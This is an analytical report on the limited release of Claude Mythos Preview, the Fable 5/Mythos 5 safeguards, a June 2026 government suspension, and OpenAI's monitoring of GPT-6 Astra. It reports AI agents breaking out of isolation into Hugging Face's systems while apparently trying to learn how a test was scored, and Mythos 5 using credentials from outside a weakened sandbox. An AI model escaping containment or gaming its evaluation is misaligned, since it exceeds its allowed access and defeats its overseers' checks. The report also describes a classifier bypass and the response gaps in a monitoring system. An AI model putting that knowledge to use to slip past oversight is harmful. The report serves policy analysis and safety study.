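*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to look for software flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important, and human contractors checked the most serious ones before Anthropic told the software's maintainers.

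The model found thousands of flaws that appeared serious. One was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks than about its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited rollout. The clearest evidence comes from the web browser Firefox. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

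That test was easier than a real attack. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the 250 trials started from crashes Opus 4.6 had already found and left out the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain the damage. Nearly every success used the same two flaws, so the 181 successes were not 181 separate ways to take over a browser. The improvement was still real, because Mythos Preview also did better than the older models when the researchers removed those two flaws.

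The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

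AISI had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The model had only a small lead on shorter, separate hacking tasks, where UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* describes its results as broadly comparable to those of other leading models, including GPT-5.4. Its advantage was in completing long attacks, but this was short-lived. In later AISI tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

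### The terms of access

Anthropic allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. It expected them to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, examine compiled programs, secure their computers and test their networks by attacking them. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme.

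Anthropic monitored the partners' use of the model but blocked very little of it. It used probes like those in its newer classifiers to watch for three kinds of use. The system card describes how Anthropic would treat each kind, for partners and in a future public model.

| Kind of use | Example | Glasswing partners | Planned for public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing a computer worm | Monitored | Blocked |
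| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Monitored | Blocked in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Finding a vulnerability | Monitored | No general block announced |

Anthropic chose not to block partners' requests because it did not want the safeguards to get in the way of their work. That is reasonable for exploits, which defenders need to show that a flaw is real. It is harder to justify for worms, since Anthropic expected innocent requests for them to be very rare. Someone using a stolen partner account could have got help until somebody noticed the alert and acted on it. By contrast, Anthropic kept its real-time classifiers for biological weapons on, with exemptions only under its access controls.

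These terms applied only to customers, so they did not reduce the risk of misaligned behaviour when Anthropic used the model itself. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In a separate risk report, Anthropic says it used the model heavily for coding and generating data. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also the one likely to pose the greatest risk from misaligned behaviour, because a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong and people tend to supervise it less closely.

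### The case for a head start

Anthropic restricted the model so that defenders could fix some software flaws before attackers started looking for them. An attacker can use a new flaw as soon as a model finds it, but a defender has to confirm the flaw, report it, write a patch and get users to install it, which can take weeks or months. If both sides got the model on the same day, attackers would be ahead for a while.

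Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. They compare the model to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random data until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way of making software safer. The researchers worry about the transition, when attackers could gain the advantage if AI companies release their models carelessly.

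The argument depends on attackers later finding the same flaws that defenders have fixed, and there is some evidence that they would. In the Firefox test, the model settled on the same two flaws in almost every trial, even when it started from different crashes. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck also found 18 cases in which somebody had already fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Neither finding measures how much the flaws found by Anthropic's model would overlap with those found by somebody else's, but both suggest that an early patch would often remove a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have found.

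The head start also has to be long enough. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The head start may have been shorter than that, given GPT-5.5's result on AISI's test. A restricted version of GPT-5.5 was already on general sale.

### Whether the framework required the restriction

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 2.2 of the policy said only that Anthropic would consider tiered access for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on the day staff began using Mythos Preview, dropped the policy's references to cyber operations. The change made little difference to the release, because version 2.2 would not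 have required a restriction either.

Under the new policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models, and automated research, and judged all four to be low or very low. It said the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy would not have stopped Anthropic from selling Mythos Preview to the public with its usual protections against biological misuse.

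The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview is good evidence that a company will sometimes limit access to a profitable model when no rule requires it. It also exposes a serious gap in Anthropic's framework. Six weeks after removing cyberattacks from its policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic decided that they were the main reason to hold back its most capable model. Because no rule required the restriction, there were no binding conditions for lifting it, and Anthropic could widen access or end the restriction without breaking a commitment.

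The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its latest Risk Report, and Anthropic included one in the system card. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline. Whether it did depends on when it publicly deployed the model. By Anthropic's account, many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. If their use counted as public deployment, the discussion was late.

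### From 50 organisations to general release

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations for which a software compromise would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

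Anthropic accepted that this was still far too few. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. But a general release would require very robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop".

A week later, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. This seems to contradict the June statement. Most likely, Anthropic had been waiting for safeguards precise enough to tell attackers from defenders, then settled for cruder ones that also blocked much legitimate security work. That was a defensible way to offer the model's other abilities to the public, but readers of the June statement would have expected a much longer wait.

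In August, Anthropic began letting business customers outside the programme use Mythos Preview's successor to scan their own code, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers would receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but could not question the model directly, so they could not ask it for an exploit. This is safer than trusting the customer's stated purpose, provided the product does limit the output. On 6 October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one of three access tiers in a larger verification programme.

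### How much software got repaired

If the head start was meant for repairing software, the number of repairs is the best available test of whether it worked. Anthropic has published more about open-source projects, which it scanned itself, than about its partners' code.

In its 22 May update, Anthropic reported that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

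*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's count of flaws of every severity on the same day. Anthropic (2026) updated the count on 2 November, by which time it included flaws found by other Claude models.

| Date | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
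| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws that Anthropic did not know to be patched tripled. Some of these will have been reported recently, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Even so, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were probably still open almost seven months after the programme began.

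The main limit on fixing flaws was people's time. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up with the reports. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies working on their own code were much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Opus 4.6. The partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, but Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed.

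According to the May update, customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through Anthropic's code-scanning product. This complicates the case for restriction, although the flaws may have been easier or less serious than those Mythos Preview found. Still, it seems that defenders who can fix the code directly benefit a lot from an ordinary model, while a better model adds little if nobody has time to read its reports.

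In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public records about five months into the programme. He counted 202 fixed flaws in the detailed ledger, but the company's dashboard showed 421, and he could not reconcile the two. The ledger also listed 247 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Of the flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings deserve more weight than those of the contractors, which nearly matched the model's in April.

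A patch also protects only the people who install it. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports Anthropic's caution that a fix by the maintainer does not mean that users have it. Publishing a fix can make users who are slow to install it less safe, because attackers can study the fix to work out what was wrong, and Mythos Preview was good at turning such known flaws into exploits. The programme clearly led to hundreds of repairs, but nobody has shown how many attacks they prevented.

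### Unauthorised users

On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly in the two weeks since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Fortune (2026) reported that the group got in partly because one of its members was a third-party contractor.

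Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread further. It does not appear to have published its findings.

The users reportedly avoided cybersecurity work, and there is no report that they harmed anyone. Avoiding that work may also explain why they could continue for so long, since probes that look for exploits and worms would be unlikely to flag ordinary tasks. To catch such users, Anthropic would need to notice odd activity on the account itself.

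Keeping the number of users small limited the model's exposure but did not keep unauthorised users out. Even if Anthropic vetted 50 organisations carefully, it still depended on the contractors of a company that supplied it with services. If hobbyists could get in on the first day, a foreign intelligence service might have done so too, and it would have been less likely to reveal this to a journalist.

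### Prudence, publicity and the partners' advantage

Simon Willison, a software developer, supports the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that opening the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers exploits for essentially all the world's software. He compares the decision with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, but says OpenAI had only a general worry about what its model might do, whereas Anthropic had specific exploits.

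In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without the details. Garrity's later difficulties with the ledger support that last complaint.

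Anthropic restricted the model largely because of its ability to exploit flaws, so Schneier's point about finding them matters less than it might seem. AISI provided outside evidence on that ability within weeks. I think the restriction was prudent in April. The case for it weakened as other companies caught up, and judging by the repair figures, defenders seem to have used only part of the time they gained.

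Anthropic benefited commercially. It got a great deal of publicity for the power of a product that few people could test, and some of the world's largest companies began building their security work around it. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) notes that the June expansion followed a confidential filing to sell shares to the public. However, Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone except its partners and offered those partners large credits. The commercial benefits don't show that the danger was invented, but they make the decision weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a restriction were simply expensive.

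The partners' advantage is less disputed, since Anthropic described it as a purpose of the programme. It wrote in May that Glasswing helps the most important defenders "gain an asymmetric advantage", meaning over attackers. Partners also gained an advantage over competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a smaller rival without access could not search its own code with the same model or learn to build products around it. In August Anthropic began working with its partners to put Mythos 5 into the products they sell, though it invited other security companies to register their interest.

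The programme benefits some people outside it, since everyone who uses Firefox gains when Mozilla fixes it. Starting with widely used software is the best way to protect many people quickly. The terms also barred partners from using the model for unrelated work, which limited their advantage to security. But Anthropic decided which companies were important enough to include, and from June it did not name them all, so an excluded company could not easily tell whether a competitor had access. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to host large projects of this kind. Such a body could also choose the partners, but in October Anthropic was still running the access programme itself.

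## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model released in two versions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that limit what it will do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Project Glasswing partners to replace Mythos Preview, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Both versions use the same weights and have the same price, which is less than half that of Mythos Preview.

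In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic also promised selected biology researchers a third combination, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on.

Anthropic went further than its rules required. Its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covered cyberattacks. In a separate framework for complying with Californian and European law, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two cyber risk tiers but said it had chosen to add protections anyway. In biology, it concluded that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear" judgement than for earlier models.

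### What happens to a risky request

If a Fable user asks for code that exploits a flaw in a web browser, the request first goes through a probe. As in Anthropic's newer classifiers, the probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful cyber work and on attacks that its automated testing tools had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks because it thinks they make widespread abuse possible.

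In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, then answers instead of Fable, and the app notifies the user. Developers who use the API get a refusal that includes the reason, unless they have set up a fallback to another model.

The same system covers most questions about biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. It also covers work on building frontier AI models, because Anthropic worries about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. This restriction also benefits Anthropic, since those developers are its competitors.

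Anthropic also said it would keep all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, flagged or not. The records let staff look for attacks that a user has spread across many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's test results support this for only some kinds of request. The Mythos 5 figures in those results are for the model without safeguards.

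| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Building a full exploit from known Firefox crashes | 8.8% | 88.4% |
| Stages completed in attacks on the engine that runs code in Chrome | 40% | 78% |
| Finding a new flaw and using it to write to a program's memory | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.8% |

Switching to Opus 4.8 removes most of the ability to build exploits, which was Anthropic's main concern, but very little of the ability to reproduce known flaws.

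### How well the blocks hold, and what they cost

Anthropic ran Fable on the Chrome test 410 times, and the classifiers flagged 407 of the attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. In related tests, Anthropic made Fable refuse flagged requests instead of handing them over, and Fable made no progress on any of the tasks. Nobody was trying to get around the safeguards in those tests, so they measure how much the classifiers cover, not how well the classifiers resist attack.

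Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Another partner sent harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. That result deserves the most weight, because an attacker with money at stake could keep trying for months. Anthropic accepted that universal jailbreaks probably can't be ruled out, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough for its staff to catch.

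Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of ordinary users' sessions, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken blocks. The blocks affected users unevenly. Most people never ask about viruses or exploits, while a biologist would have been unable to use Fable for most of a working day. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that went to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model sooner.

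### The capability stays in the weights

Fable is a restricted version of the same model as Mythos, so anyone who steals its weights gets Mythos. Anthropic wrote that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It didn't think such states were currently prioritising this, and said it was still developing its protections. Its ASL-3 security standard was not designed to stop a state that specifically targets the company.

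One of its biology tests suggests what a thief would gain. Six biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken about 72 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to establish much, but Anthropic considered this its strongest piece of evidence that the model might substitute for rare expertise.

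Restricting which customers can use a model also doesn't change how the model behaves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to contain the model. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them. The September version did so in 21% and the November version in 3.1%. This is a large fall, although the rates are weak evidence about everyday use because most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping.

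### Ways to reduce the capability itself

A developer that wants the dangerous skill out of the weights has roughly three options. It can keep the relevant material out of the training data, try to remove the knowledge after training, or release a smaller or weaker model.

The best evidence is for filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some models, they first removed text related to biological weapons, using a list of suspicious terms and then a classifier. These filtered models performed much worse on that subject and no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as methods applied after the initial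 training, which tend to fail within a few dozen steps. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The method worked better on larger models. In the largest, its effect on medical text was like training with 1/7,000 of the computing power. An Anthropic study had a less encouraging result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried filtering out material on weapons of mass destruction, which reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on harmful questions by only a third.

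Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. It also seems unlikely to work for hacking, which depends on the same coding knowledge that makes the model worth buying. Biology may have a similar problem at this level of ability. Mythos-class models beat specialised software at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them to do this.

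Removing knowledge after training, or "unlearning", takes less computing power than retraining on filtered data, but the removal has mostly failed to last. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tested an ideal case by training a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. The imitation seemed to lack the knowledge, but a little further training brought it back. They made the removal last by adding random noise to the weights of a copy of an unlearned model, then training the copy on the unlearned model's answers. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest form of this method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but it saved little computing power, using 60 to 80% as much as that full training run.

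Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, combined the two approaches. They trained a small model on Wikipedia in a way that directed its knowledge of biology into a reserved part of the weights, then deleted that part. Further training eventually restored the knowledge, but it took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. The technique suggests a different way to make two versions like Fable and Mythos, in which vetted users would get the whole model and the public would get it with the reserved part deleted. Nobody has shown that this works on a model anywhere near as large as Mythos 5.

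The simplest option is to use a weaker model. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI had Wallace, Watkins and colleagues train them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the resulting models were still less capable in these areas than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High. Further training did not make up for the weaker starting point in this case, though a better-funded attacker might get further. Anthropic applies the same logic to individual requests when it uses Opus 4.8.

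A reduced public version would have helped Anthropic against jailbreaks but not much against theft. Anthropic wanted its partners and staff to have the full capability, so the full weights would still have been on its servers, where someone could steal them.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Fable three days after it went on sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to suspend all access to both versions by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce.

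The order was an export control, a legal limit on giving sensitive technology to foreigners. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign customers in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone, including the vetted American companies in Project Glasswing. Its older models stayed available.

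The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business is a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to prompt Fable that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to CyberScoop, the report alarmed the administration.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said the letter gave no details of the concern, and that the bypass technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling a product over such a narrow bypass would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

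Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but it backed the claim with a test that others can repeat. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. According to Anthropic, Fable's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and Amazon's technique bypassed only this margin.

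If that is right, the remedy achieved little beyond satisfying the government. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws, so the attacker gets much the same help unless that model's own safeguards stop the request. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

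Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic said that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

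Alongside the return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also promised to tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and to set aside computing power for their research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have given both sides a shared basis for their arguments on 12 June.

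This was a full de-deployment that covered even some internal use, but nothing in Anthropic's framework called for it. The company thought throughout that the model was safe enough to sell. The order did not cover training, so Anthropic could keep developing a successor.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model within hours. It is weaker evidence that a developer could withdraw a model that businesses depend on. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but after three days few of them can have built much on it, and they could go back to Opus 4.8.

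### How the restrictions loosened

Anthropic released two more versions of the pair in 2026, each time with identical weights for Fable and Mythos.

| Public version | Available from | What happened to flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Opus 4.8 took cyber requests and most biology and chemistry |
| Fable 5, after the suspension | 1 July | A new classifier caught Amazon's technique and more harmless coding |
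| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Users could look for flaws in source code; fewer mistaken blocks than at the June launch |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | About 55% fewer blocks than 5.1; biology went to the newer Opus 5 |

In September, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which is very close to what Amazon's researchers had tricked Fable 5 into doing. The government had restricted Fable 5 over that behaviour in June, less than three months earlier. The change supports Anthropic's view that the danger lay in exploits and not in finding flaws, though it could also mean that the company's standards had slipped as its competitors caught up. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1.

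Help Net Security reported that cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop could come from better classifiers or from a narrower idea of what to block, and resistance to jailbreaks doesn't show which. The remaining safeguards seem to reduce scientific performance only slightly on one benchmark of scientific computing tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes such gaps to the safeguards. The benchmark covers many kinds of science, so the safeguards could still reduce performance on biology tasks by far more.

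Anthropic's ordinary models caught up with the restricted ones. On a set of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is roughly level with Opus 5.5 on its other tests of this skill. Restricting one product doesn't contain a capability for long if the company's next ordinary product has it too, so Anthropic also limits what Opus 5.5 will do for people it has not vetted. A substitute model only works if it is weak enough at this skill, which is probably why Fable 5.2 still sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and not to a newer Opus.

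### Verification programmes and their records

By November, organisations could apply for fewer restrictions through two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program is for security teams and covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 as well as the ordinary Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for researchers in biology and medicine. These programmes are closer to OpenAI's Trusted Access than to the original Glasswing. Business customers outside the cyber programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's code-scanning product.

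Anthropic also changed its data retention rules. In June it required 30 days of retention for all traffic on these models, and admitted that this had real downsides with its customers. By November, 30 days was only the default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated monitoring on requests and answers stored on the customer's own systems, so that the customer could keep zero data retention.

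That is a sensible compromise for honest customers. But the organisation where any misuse occurred would hold the evidence, whose value depends on whether the employee or intruder responsible could alter or delete the records before the monitoring checks them.

The alternative was not ready when Anthropic released version 5.2. Until it is, eligible members of the cyber programme that already had zero data retention may keep that arrangement while using Mythos 5.2. Anthropic can still check their requests as they arrive. But for some of the customers with the fewest restrictions, it has given up the stored records it said in June it needed to detect attacks spread across many requests.

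## GPT-6 Astra: limited release of a model above the Critical threshold

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had placed a model above the higher of its two thresholds. It began releasing the model two days later. Anthropic's framework had not required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's framework applies to a Critical model even if OpenAI never releases it.

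### The July incident and the August pauses

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test run by OpenAI. Astra was not involved. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. METR found in an independent investigation, published in August, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to work in isolation. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

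OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August without giving its exact dates. It mentioned no pause in pretraining or in sales of its existing models.

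Astra did unexpectedly well in tests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights.

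Work that met the controls continued. By 18 August this included some of Astra's training and evaluations, but OpenAI still had to move "a significant number of workloads" to more secure environments before they could resume. It moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because it needed this research to find out whether it could safely resume the rest. But safety work can be more dangerous than other work. It includes testing how well a model can hack, and the July attack began in such a test.

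OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. According to OpenAI, the larger runs were for future versions of Astra, so the delay did not stop it from preparing Astra itself for release. Staff used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. They restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements for its training environment were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

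The pause was partial throughout. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is plausible, but it published no figures for the cost or the length of the delays.

### The monitoring system

Before July, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools. Since 7 August, it has also covered every other use of Astra with tools.

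The monitoring has several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. For top-priority alerts, which signal a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are "expected to pause the activity". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the activity is "immediately halted", which is stronger than what OpenAI promised.

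So up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the model. Astra spent many hours on the hardest exploits in OpenAI's tests, but an hour is long enough to copy a password or send a file.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. Constantin overstates this as "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored work used half of a cluster's computing power, the monitoring would need about another tenth of the cluster's computing power.

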